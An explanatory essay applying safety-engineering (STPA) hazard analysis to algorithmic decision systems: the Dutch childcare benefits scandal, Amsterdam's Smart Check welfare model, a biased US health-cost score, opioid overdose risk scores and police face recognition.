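Removing the model would not have prevented all the discrimination, because officials also discriminated without it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

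### What the reviewers knew

An official always decided on the selected applications, so the process formally had human oversight. But the tax authority told the regulator that this official did not know why the system had selected the case. Amnesty International calls the model a black box for this reason. However, the office could have examined how the model scored applications, because it had scorecards that listed every indicator with its points.

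Reviewers did not know what had raised a file's score, which might have kept them from repeating the model's reasoning. But they still knew that the file was among the riskiest of the month, and they could see the applicant's nationality in the case system. Mixing in unlabelled, randomly chosen files would have hidden which ones the model had flagged and shown how often ordinary applications contained the same mistakes.

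Better information would have helped reviewers only to a limited extent, because the office applied the rules strictly until the end of 2019. Officials were expected to treat a parent's mistake as a reason to stop the benefit even when they could see it was innocent.

### How a small error became a large debt

In 2004 the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in distressing cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the benefits office had to work like a machine and that exceptions would jam it, according to the parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") (Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag, 2020). Van Nispen (2024), presenting the findings of a second parliamentary inquiry, added that the legislature had left the meaning of an important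 article of the law unclear. That article later played a part in the office's "all-or-nothing" approach.

Under this approach, a parent who had not paid their full share of the costs could lose the entire benefit. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, and a parent receives €11,000 towards it but pays only €900 of the remaining €1,000. If the office adjusted the benefit in proportion to the childcare costs actually paid, it would reclaim about €92. Under all-or-nothing recovery, it would reclaim the full €11,000. Poorer parents received larger benefits, so they also had more to repay.

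A second rule made such debts harder to repay. According to Amnesty International, parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters automatically got a further label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", if they had to repay more than €3,000, without any check of their intentions. The label barred them from paying in instalments. The all-or-nothing rule could create a large debt from a small mistake, and the office then treated the size of the debt as evidence of bad faith. Of the 26,054 childcare applications that the model selected, 3,085 (12 per cent) led to this label, compared with 612 of 66,828 (0.9 per cent) for housing benefit. Since the model selected both sets, much of the difference is probably due to the larger sums at stake in childcare.

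The office also had a financial motive to be strict, because it had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection. It did not always give parents the warnings the law required. Before stopping a benefit, officials were supposed to request information, send a reminder if the reply was missing or incomplete, and wait for the deadline to pass. In a sample of 600 childcare files the model had selected, 221 parents did not reply fully, and officials sent a reminder to 71 of them. Some procedures combined the reminder with the decision to stop payment.

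### Why appeals failed

Parents who asked which document was missing or which detail was wrong often got no answer, so they did not know what to contest. Some still succeeded at the first stage, an objection to the office itself. In the same sample of 600 files, parents filed 67 objections or requests for revision, and the office accepted 46 of them, perhaps because the parents had by then supplied the missing document. Managers should have realized from this success rate of more than two thirds that many of the original decisions were wrong or premature.

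Judges accepted the all-or-nothing rule when people went to court. The country's highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, approved the rule in 2011 and kept to it until October 2019. In *Tussen wet en recht*, Van Ettekoven (2021), the division's president, attributes this to the wording of the law and the abuse of benefits at the time, but concedes that the court could have helped to correct the system sooner. Advocatie's *Raad van State biedt excuses aan voor te strenge lijn in toeslagenaffaire* reports that the court later expressed regret. *Ongekend onrecht* judges the court more harshly, holding that the law never required such strictness. The court's change of course in 2019 supports that view.

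Warnings had reached the government long before. In August 2013 civil servants at the social affairs ministry pointed out that full recovery severely punished parents who had acted in ignorance. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, but the authorities regarded it as an isolated case they had already dealt with. In STPA terms, the control structure had feedback, but the people who received it did not use it to change the rule.

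### Families, fines and compensation

The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Computable reported that the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million that year for processing nationality data. The government promised each wrongly accused parent at least €30,000, so the fine equals the minimum compensation for about 92 parents.

By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims and 19,000 had received compensation. The number of real victims is still uncertain. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, based on seven sources and internal documents, that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). At €30,000 each, they received at least €600 million. The ministry is not asking for the money back,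 but the errors delayed help for people who had suffered real injustice (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026).

The government has finished nearly all its individual assessments, according to its latest progress report, which the parliamentary monitor 1848.nl published as *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Many parents are still waiting for compensation for damage that exceeds the standard amount. According to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026), the foundation that handles most of these claims completes about 300 a month but would have to complete at least 675 for the government to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.

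### How much of the harm came from the model

Most recognised victims of the scandal cannot have come to the office's attention through the model's selection, although popular accounts often treat the scandal as the work of an algorithm. The model selected more than 80,000 people, of whom the government has recognised about 5,500 as victims, but 19,000 parents had already received compensation by mid-2021. Many victims had used childcare providers that the office was investigating for organised fraud, and it pursued whole groups of their clients together. The office did add the model's scores to some of those investigations, although the consultancy PwC later found that this had not directly led it to correct or stop benefits.

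The government's 2024 study also tested whether officials treated people more harshly after the model selected them. It compared 600 childcare files selected by the model with 600 that the office had selected because the benefit was high. Letters, requests for evidence and referrals were broadly similar in both groups. Excluding files chosen because they belonged to recognised victims, the government had recognised 146 of 500 people in the model's group as victims, and 145 of 500 in the other. However, officials marked 233 of the model's files for special handling, which meant manually checking every later change, compared with 186 of the others.

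These results suggest that the office's procedures could ruin a family regardless of how it was selected, but they do not rule out harm from the model. The researchers chose equal numbers of files with each outcome, such as a reduced or stopped benefit, so the comparison cannot show whether the cases the model selected lost their benefits more often. They also did not examine whether the selection was justified. The office's own officials read the files, though two outside professors reviewed the design and results.

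The expected harm to a parent is the probability of selection multiplied by the expected harm after selection. The model influenced the probability of selection, while law and administration largely determined the harm that followed. If the rules had been proportionate, a discriminatory model would still have wronged people, but mostly through delay, paperwork and unjustified suspicion. Under the actual rules, the office would still have ruined families even with a perfectly fair model, but it would not have singled out foreigners and the poor.

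Parents who had committed no fraud had to repay large sums and lived under suspicion for years. The table lists the hazards that led to this loss and the controls that were missing or too weak.

| Hazard | What created it | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| The office investigates some groups more than others without good reason | Nationality indicators; searches by nationality | A monthly comparison of false alarms by group |
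| An official judges a suspect file without knowing the reason for suspicion | Scores without explanations | Reasons for each score, or randomly chosen files mixed in |
| Payment stops before the parent has had a fair chance to reply | Missing reminders, or reminders sent with the decision | A block on stopping payment before the deadline |
| A parent owes far more than the mistake was worth | All-or-nothing recovery | Proportionate recovery and a hardship clause |
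| A parent cannot spread the repayments | A label based on the size of the debt | Individual evidence of intent |
| A wrong decision stands for years | Unexplained decisions and deferential courts | Access to the evidence and a judicial test of proportionality |

Only the first two rows concern the model, and the searches by nationality in the first row did not require the model. An analyst who examined only the software would have missed the rest.

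### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam developed Smart Check, its welfare-fraud model, with these dangers in mind. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of it in 2025, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical account. The city disclosed its code and documents and ran the journalists' tests on data that privacy law barred it from sharing. This was unusual, as Rotterdam had told the same journalists that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the EU AI Act, with its rules for high-risk systems, was not yet law.

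Smart Check was meant to replace the first screening of welfare applications, in which staff choose the ones an investigator should examine. The investigator could demand bank statements from a flagged applicant, summon them or visit their home, but a flag did not lead to automatic refusal. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, no bias against vulnerable groups and better results than its caseworkers achieved.

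The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets users see how much each input adds to a score. It used 15 inputs, none of which stated the applicant's sex or ethnic background, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The training data came from past investigations, which created two difficulties. The city admitted that its label, "investigation-worthy", was open to interpretation, and more than half of the training cases had that label, although the manual process flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients.

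### The bias before launch

Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality 30 per cent more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one.

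These comparisons use the city's chosen measure, wrongly flagged people as a share of everyone in the group. Lighthouse's figures for the original model (in per cent) give different impressions depending on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone in the group | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who should not have been flagged | 25.9 | 43.9 |
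| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6 | 33.3 |

On the third measure, the false positive rate, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing to justify an investigation were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged than their Dutch counterparts. The city's measure makes the gap look smaller because it divides by everyone, including those the model flagged correctly. On the fourth measure, Dutch applicants were worse off, because a larger share of the flags against them were wrong.

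The city tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, that is, changing how much each past case counted. Among cases labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to everyone else. It did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link between nationality and the label, so inputs that stood in for nationality became less useful for predicting the label.

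The method worked on the old applications, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the city had not tried to correct other differences, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children grew.

### Why fairness measures conflict

The four measures in the table cannot all be equal across groups unless the groups are alike or the model is close to perfect. A group's base rate, *p*, is the share of its members who are true cases. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those cases that the model flags, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its flags that are correct.

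In a group of N people, the model then catches p × TPR × N true cases. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who are not true cases gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

A model can seem to treat two groups of 1,000 people identically if, in each group, half of its flags are right and it catches 60 per cent of true cases.

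| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 10% |
| True cases | 200 | 100 |
| True cases caught | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 60 |
| People who are not true cases | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

An innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the other group, only because more of group A's members are true cases. To lower group A's false positive rate to 6.7 per cent, the model would have to make no more than 53 wrong flags there. If it still caught 120 true cases, 69 per cent of its flags in group A would be right, so a flag would mean something different in each group. If half of its flags were right, as now, it could catch only 53 true cases, or 27 per cent of those in group A.

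The formula rules out equality on every measure at once when base rates differ and the model makes mistakes, but a better model can reduce all the gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in comparing this to a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one bias always increases another. If 90 per cent of flags were right in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 1.7 per cent for Group A and 0.7 per cent for the other group. Group A's rate would still be higher, but far fewer innocent people in either group would face an investigation.

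Caseworkers supplied the labels in the Amsterdam data, and the figures imply that they marked about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants as worth investigating. This difference in base rates accounts for much of the gap in false positive rates. But if caseworkers were quicker to suspect foreigners, the base rates partly reflect that suspicion. The formula cannot detect this bias, because it holds whether or not the labels are biased.

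Amsterdam therefore had to choose a measure. It wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, and thought the share of flags that were wrong was more a measure of efficiency.

### The pilot

From June to August 2023, the reweighted model screened all incoming applications, and its flags now had real consequences. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. The number of investigations mostly rose, but they were barely more likely to find something than those under the manual process.

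A plausible explanation for the excess of investigations is that true cases were more common in Amsterdam's training data than among new applicants. As an illustration, a model that catches half of the true cases and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the others looks useful when half of all cases are true, because 63 per cent of its flags are right. If only one new applicant in ten is a true case, 16 per cent of its flags are right. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold would easily have solved the problem.

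Neither the journalists nor the city could readily explain why the bias had changed direction. Reweighting adjusts a model to the patterns in old data, and the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. Chance may also have affected the result, since it was based on only three months of applications. The result may also reflect who applied and who judged the cases, since the manual process had also wrongly investigated women more often than men and Dutch applicants more often than others. A direct comparison with the manual process might have helped, but the city had completely replaced that process during the pilot.

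### Whether stopping was a success

In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve Smart Check. The city had handled much of the project well by the standards of safety engineering. It stated its aims in advance, tested the model where mistakes could not hurt anyone, limited the first live use to three months and stopped when the results missed the aims. The tax authority, by contrast, ran its model for more than six years, and first suspended it because it needed the reviewers to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints.

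Stopping was also fairly easy, because Smart Check was biased and not very useful. The city would have faced a harder choice if the model had found far more irregularities while wrongly flagging more women. The pilot exposed real applicants to wrongful investigations. The city could have found the same bias with less risk by running the model alongside the manual process without acting on its flags.

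Some critics thought the city should never have reached that stage. The council that represents Amsterdam's welfare clients objected to the project. According to the MIT Technology Review article that 1619 Education republished, the critic Hans de Zwart considered it a threat to recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could remove, while Paul de Koning, who worked on it for the city, saw progress towards a fairer and more transparent system. They differ partly over what counts as a loss. Better accuracy and equal error rates reduce the loss from wrongful investigations, but even a perfectly fair model causes a loss if claimants find it unacceptable to be scored as potential fraudsters at all.

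Research on benefit recipients suggests that the second view is common. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it. The best time for a city to hear such objections is when it lists the losses, before it has paid for a model. Some projects now map municipal algorithms with the people affected. A city may still use a model despite claimants' objections, since taxpayers also have an interest in preventing fraud, but it should then explain why the expected benefit justifies a harm that claimants have said they will not accept.

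After shelving the Smart Check model, Amsterdam was left with its manual screening, which had also shown biases. The hazard is that a city investigates some groups more than others without good reason, and this can happen without a model. The tests the city developed for Smart Check would work equally well on its caseworkers' decisions.

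## Hazard analysis of risk scores and face recognition

The Dutch welfare models were trained on officials' past decisions. American hospitals have relied on a score trained on past spending, which put Black patients at a disadvantage even though its developers had left race out of the data. The software worked as specified, but the developers had made a mistake in choosing what to predict. Jatho and colleagues argue that STPA, the method that starts from losses and maps who controls what, could expose such a choice before anyone uses the model. They tried it on a score for prescription-drug misuse and on police face recognition.

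### A health score that predicted spending

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial scores to help choose who gets one. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used. Besides the score's results, they had its inputs, its target and the patients' later medical records, which outside researchers usually cannot see.

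The study compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The score used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

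Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients at the 97th percentile of risk scores had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 among white patients with the same score. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with equal scores. These severity measurements strengthen the result because a count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor.

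A developer who tested the score against its own target, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5 per cent they cost $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty with transport or time off work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

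To estimate how much the bias affected admission, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are not available to a model in advance, so the second figure measures the size of the bias and does not forecast what a corrected score would achieve.

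### What a different target changed

Three new models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained on the hospital's data are a better guide to what developers could achieve. The models differed only in what they predicted. The table shows the percentage of all costs and illnesses that each model captured in its top 3 per cent of patients, and the percentage of those patients who were Black. "Avoidable costs" are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

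| Target | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5 | 10.5 | 14.1 |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1 | 14.8 | 26.7 |

If a hospital's risk score predicted chronic conditions instead of total costs, the patients in the top group would account for about a quarter less of its spending but about 40 per cent more of the illness. The proportion of Black patients in that group would nearly double. Any of the three targets might have seemed reasonable at the design stage, since sicker people cost more on average.

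The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The company and the researchers then replaced the cost target with an index of cost and health, without changing the other inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The manufacturer corrected the label itself, whereas Amsterdam had reweighted cases with a doubtful label. The manufacturer's result comes from existing records, not from a new score in use.

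Doctors were a weak control on the score's bias, correcting only a small part of it even though they also saw information from patients' records. Among the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and selecting those with the worst predicted health in each score band would have produced 26.9 per cent. Practical matters, such as which clinic a patient attended, also affected enrolment, so the doctors may not be entirely to blame.

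In safety engineering terms, the hazard is that a hospital allocates care using a measure that understates some patients' needs. The loss is that a seriously ill person goes without help. Developers cannot remove unequal access to health care, just as a nuclear plant's designers cannot control the wind, but they can choose a prediction target that does not give patients lower scores because they have less access to care.

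Illness is also a proxy for what the programme should target, which is how much a patient would benefit, and some very sick patients may gain little from an extra nurse. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) explains that a person's risk is relatively easy to predict but may not match the benefit from help, which is hard to learn. Estimates of that benefit from ordinary records may be biased because other factors influenced who got help in the past.

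### An STPA of a prescription-drug score

Jatho and colleagues suggest that STPA could have revealed the need to check the hospital score for racial disparities early in its development. They did not test this. Their main case was a different score, which many American doctors and pharmacists see before they prescribe or dispense opioids and other controlled drugs.

The states record such prescriptions in databases called prescription drug monitoring programmes, and software turns a patient's records into a risk score. The leading product is Bamboo Health's NarxCare. Its overdose risk score runs from 0 to 999, according to McElfresh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms*. Counts of its use vary. Jatho and colleagues confirmed machine-learning scores in 27 of 51 jurisdictions, while *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms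 in Pain Management 2009–2024* reports NarxCare in 52 of 54 monitoring programmes.

The team had five machine-learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA specialist. They had no access to a working score or its data, so they modelled a hypothetical system from user manuals, pharmacy procedures, legal references and published research. Their stakeholders included patients and their families, doctors, pharmacists, developers and state officials. None of the seven took part as a patient, doctor or pharmacist, which is a weakness in a method that defines a loss by what stakeholders find unacceptable. The team credits the sociologist with improving both of its analyses, so a member with a different background might well have changed them further.

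The team listed 30 possible losses and combined them into five groups:

- death, injury or disability, including untreated pain
- unequal benefits or harms
- social and economic injury, such as a damaged reputation, trouble at work or a breach of privacy
- poorer health care, including abandonment by a doctor and the loss of doctors' freedom to use their own judgement
- pressure towards crime or unsafe treatment, as when a patient in pain buys drugs illegally

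It then identified 11 hazards. Some concern treatment, such as over-prescribing, under-prescribing and a patient giving up on the medical system. Others concern the score, such as a value that is too high or too low, a leak, biased data and too many false positives or negatives.

This list is loose by the stricter standard of Leveson and Thomas. It treats biased data as a hazard, when it is a possible cause of one, much like a brake failure, and it includes abandonment among both the losses and the hazards. Confusing causes with hazards matters in practice because a company could clean up its data and consider that hazard closed, while patients from one group still got inflated scores because of a poorly chosen target.

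The control structure had seven main loops, and the team analysed the two it considered most important. In the patient care loop, the control action is the risk score, which influences how a clinician treats the patient. In the data decisions loop, developers define the problem, set the model's objective and choose the data and features. Including this second loop lets analysts examine decisions developers made years earlier in the same way as decisions clinicians make during care.

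### From unsafe actions to requirements

The two loops produced 13 unsafe control actions, four in patient care and nine in development. Jatho and colleagues describe these as a ready-made list of requirements but do not write the requirements out. The table traces three of the actions, each to a loss that the researchers list. The last column illustrates how a developer or state might respond.

| Unsafe control action | Hazard | Loss | Possible requirement |
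|---|---|---|---|
| The system has no score and shows zero | A doctor over-prescribes to a patient prone to addiction | Death | Show that the score is missing and tell the doctor to check the patient's history |
| The system gives a score that is too high | A clinician withholds effective treatment or abandons the patient | Untreated pain; use of illegal drugs | Forbid refusal on the score alone; require a clinical reason and a plan for other care |
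| Developers set an objective that does not fit the programme's goal | Patients get misleading scores and miss the best treatment | Death or disability; unequal treatment | Before release, show in each group that acting on the score reduces overdoses |

An accuracy test might catch the inflated score but probably not the misleading zero, because the model never calculated a score for that patient. The remedy is to change the display and the clinic's procedure.

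The team also listed hazards that could arise from providing the score even when it is correct. A clinician who sees the number might abandon a patient, choose a less effective treatment or drive the patient away from medicine. STPA's standard questions require analysts to consider whether providing the score could itself do harm, whereas someone checking a model's error rates assumes that clinicians should have it.

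### Drug diversion or overdose deaths

Jatho and colleagues found an important mismatch between the system's goal and its target. Officials promoted the scores as a way to reduce opioid addiction and overdoses, but according to the analysis, the scores are designed to minimise diversion, meaning the illegal distribution or misuse of prescribed drugs. Diversion and opioid prescribing fell as states adopted monitoring programmes, but overdose deaths rose. The team concluded that the system might be working against its stated goal. The national figures are weak evidence for this, because illegal drugs also became more dangerous over those years.

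The premise is doubtful for the best-known score. Bamboo Health released technical documentation in September 2023, seven months after the STPA. Drawing on that documentation, *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company trained its baseline model on more than 5,000 accidental overdose deaths and 500,000 patients who had not died of an overdose. Overdose death is a target much closer to the public goal than diversion is. Jatho and colleagues had some indication of this at the time, since they quote state manuals that call key variables "predictive of unintentional overdose death". They may be right about the wider aims of the monitoring programmes, but they did not establish what the leading score predicts.

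Even a score that predicted deaths perfectly would not be enough for doctors to know how to prevent them, because data on who died do not show which response would have kept a patient alive. One high-risk patient might need treatment for addiction, another a lower dose, and a third a supply of naloxone, the drug that reverses an opioid overdose. For some, suddenly refusing a prescription could increase the danger.

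### How a warning becomes a refusal

The patient care loop also gives clinicians an incentive to turn patients away. Doctors and pharmacists have reason to worry about the combined risk of all their patients, as well as each patient's own risk. Refusing someone with a high score lowers the combined risk and protects the clinician, regardless of the effect on the patient. Jatho and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

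A patient who cannot get a prescription may buy drugs illegally, with no doctor to control the dose. A monitoring database records drugs that pharmacies dispense, so it would show only that this patient had stopped receiving opioids. Officials who judged the programme by its own data could mistake this for a success. They would need feedback from hospitals and death records to notice the error.

Journalists and lawyers raised the problem before the STPA or independently of it. Wired's *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (2021) describes a 32-year-old student in Michigan with endometriosis, a painful disease of the womb lining, who had managed her pain for years partly with opioids and went to hospital in July 2020. In a law article, Oliva and Pendo (2025) argue that clinicians who rely too heavily on the scores turn away or mistreat people with addiction, chronic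 pain and other disabilities, and that patients could challenge this as disability discrimination.

McElfresh and colleagues expect some clinicians to use the overdose score to refuse or discharge patients, because some already use the underlying prescription records that way. This is good evidence that the hazard exists, but it does not show how many refusals the score adds beyond those the records alone would have caused.

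The choice of risk indicators could make refusals more common for some patients than for others. *Dosing Discrimination* criticises indicators such as the payment method, the distance a patient travels, the number of prescribers, and any history of crime or sexual trauma. Poor patients are more likely to lack insurance and to live far from a clinic, so such indicators could make poverty look like drug-seeking. Wang and colleagues took a narrower set of core features from the 2023 documentation, covering doses, prescriptions, prescribers and pharmacies. Even these could raise the score of a patient who sees several specialists for several illnesses.

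McElfresh and colleagues also found that the company's materials conflicted on how the score should be used, a weakness that a careful map of the system should reveal. The company marketed the score as a way to raise awareness, not as a basis for clinical decisions, but the user guides recommended specific actions for different score ranges. A pharmacist cannot follow both, and a state cannot judge whether clinicians misuse a score until somebody settles its intended use.

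### Errors among a million patients

Jatho and colleagues take their error rates from the economist Angela Kilby, who built models from data and features like those behind the commercial scores. Of the 1 per cent of patients with the highest scores, only 11 per cent were true cases, and these made up 37 per cent of all true cases.

| | True cases | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 |
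| Not flagged | about 1,870 | about 988,130 | 990,000 |
| Total | about 2,970 | about 997,030 | 1,000,000 |

The total number of true cases is 1,100 ÷ 0.37, or about 2,970. The model wrongly flags eight people for every one it flags correctly, and it misses nearly two thirds of the true cases. Yet it classifies 98.9 per cent of patients correctly. A model that flagged nobody would classify 99.7 per cent correctly, because true cases are so rare.

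A patient flagged by such a model is 37 times as likely to be a true case as a patient chosen at random, so the model has some use. Whether 8,900 false alarms are tolerable depends on how doctors respond to a flag. If a doctor offers each flagged patient naloxone and a longer appointment, a false alarm takes some time and may cause some embarrassment. If the doctor stops treatment, 8,900 people lose it because of a false alarm, and even the 1,100 true cases may be worse off.

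Later tests suggest that high error rates are common. Wang and colleagues tried to reconstruct NarxCare's score from its documentation, using Californian prescription records and a large set of insurance claims. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, ranged from 0.01 to 0.32 across their models, compared with the 0.75 the company reported. They could not observe the outcome behind the company's figure, so they predicted who would receive medication for opioid addiction in the Californian data and who would be diagnosed with opioid-related harm in the claims data. Because the outcomes differ, the comparison casts doubt on the company's figure but does not refute it.

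One possible explanation is the makeup of the company's training sample. It contained about 5,000 deaths and 500,000 other patients, so roughly one patient in a hundred had died. If the company calculated the model's precision on a similar mixture, precision would be much lower where deaths are rarer. At one death per thousand patients, a precision of 0.75 would fall to about 0.23, even if the model recognised deaths and survivors equally well in both groups.

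A different opioid score, built by the medical records company Epic, missed an even larger share of cases in its first outside evaluation. Researchers compared the score with what happened to 704,764 patients at 92 primary care clinics. According to Filter's *Primary Care "Opioid Risk Scores" Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, more than 2,000 had an overdose or a new diagnosis of opioid addiction, and the score had flagged 185 of them. Most of the patients it flagged had neither an overdose nor a new diagnosis.

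The veterans' health service uses a score called STORM to estimate a patient's risk of an overdose or suicide-related event, and the dashboard suggests ways to reduce that risk. Strombotne, Legler and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*, ran a randomised trial in which medical centres had to have a team from several professions review high-risk patients. Patients under the mandate had lower mortality from all causes. Because the trial tested a response to the score, it does not show whether a simpler way of choosing patients would have worked as well. McElfresh and colleagues note that STORM predicts less accurately for older, non-white and female veterans, so a programme can save lives overall and still serve some groups worse.

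In 2023, McElfresh and colleagues found that nobody had evaluated how the NarxCare platform's overdose score affected patients. A 2025 review, *Are Treatment Services Ready for the Use of Big Data Analytics*, still found no evidence that the platform was safe or reduced overdose deaths.

### Face recognition as a chain of developers' decisions

For the second STPA, four machine-learning researchers and the STPA specialist modelled a police face recognition system from patents, company descriptions, legal requirements and official testimony. Police submit a photograph of an unknown person, and the software returns similar faces from a database. The FBI alone received 152,565 search requests between December 2017 and April 2019, almost 9,000 a month. Some agencies had trained teams who checked the results, while in others a single investigator with little or no training ran the searches.

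The team separated losses to society, such as wrongful convictions and mass surveillance, from losses to individuals, such as a job or scholarship missed because of a wrongful arrest. It identified 21 hazards, including a false match, a wrongly issued warrant, an investigator's misplaced confidence in the result, and a search in which every face the software returns is wrong because the actual perpetrator is not in the database.

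The control structure had an operational side, where police use the software, and a development side, where a company builds it. The team analysed the development side and treated the developers' choices as control actions in three phases: framing the problem and choosing data, modelling, and monitoring after release. It found 32 unsafe control actions. One is failing to include social harm in the definition of success. The company might then report high accuracy without explaining how false matches arise or whom they affect. If an investigator trusts a match too much, a court may issue a warrant and the police may arrest someone who merely resembles the suspect. Requiring developers to measure false matches in each group and report them with every result would break this chain of events.

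Some choices are hazardous either way, such as whether to update the photographs in a face recognition database. If a company keeps old photographs, the software misses people who have aged. But each update is another chance for mislabelled or manipulated pictures to enter the database. A requirement to update the data is therefore incomplete unless somebody also checks the new pictures.

The tables still need expert review. One entry combines the number of candidates with the match threshold and associates high settings with more false matches. That is correct for the number of candidates, but with an ordinary similarity score, a higher threshold makes false matches rarer. An engineer who followed the entry literally would adjust the threshold in the wrong direction.

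Jatho and colleagues use New York to explain why high accuracy may not be enough. If police ran one search for each of about 5.4 million adults and 99.9 per cent of the results were right, about 5,400 would be wrong. At the FBI's rate of 9,000 searches a month, the same accuracy would produce about nine errors a month. The figure is more worrying if it means that the software wrongly accepts one in every thousand non-matching faces, because a single search of a database of 5.4 million people could then return about 5,400 wrong candidates. Vendors therefore need to state what they count as an error and how large a database they tested.

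A claim that accuracy exceeds 99 per cent for every group can also hide a large gap between groups. One group may have one error per thousand searches (99.9 per cent accuracy) while another has ten (99.0 per cent).

### Wrongful arrests in Detroit

Detroit police have arrested two innocent people by following the path in the STPA scenario. They arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches. A face recognition search had matched a poor-quality image from a shop camera to his old driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who had seen only the video had then picked him out of a set of photographs. In February 2023, they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, on suspicion of carjacking after a face recognition search matched her and the victim identified her.

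Face recognition software selects people who resemble the suspect, so a later identification of one of them is not an independent check. When Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that officers would no longer make arrests based only on a match, or only on a photo line-up that directly followed one. This control belongs to the operational side of the system, which Jatho and colleagues drew but did not analyse in detail. Better measurements by developers might have made the officers more cautious, but a rule requiring independent evidence would protect people even when the software is wrong.

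These cases show that the hazard is real, but not how often it occurs. Measuring that would require counting the searches that led to arrests and how many of those arrests were mistaken.

### Whether the method found the problems

The study by Jatho and colleagues shows that STPA can organise known social harms, but it provides little evidence that a team would discover unknown ones, because people who already know about a problem can easily place it in a diagram. They say that they used STPA to derive the wrongful warrant scenario mechanically, without unstructured reflection, but Williams's arrest had made national news more than two years before they published. They also say that they found the prescription score's mismatched target at once using STPA, whereas earlier researchers had needed substantial work to identify it. However, the team had read some of that earlier work, including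 Kilby's, to learn how the scores operated.

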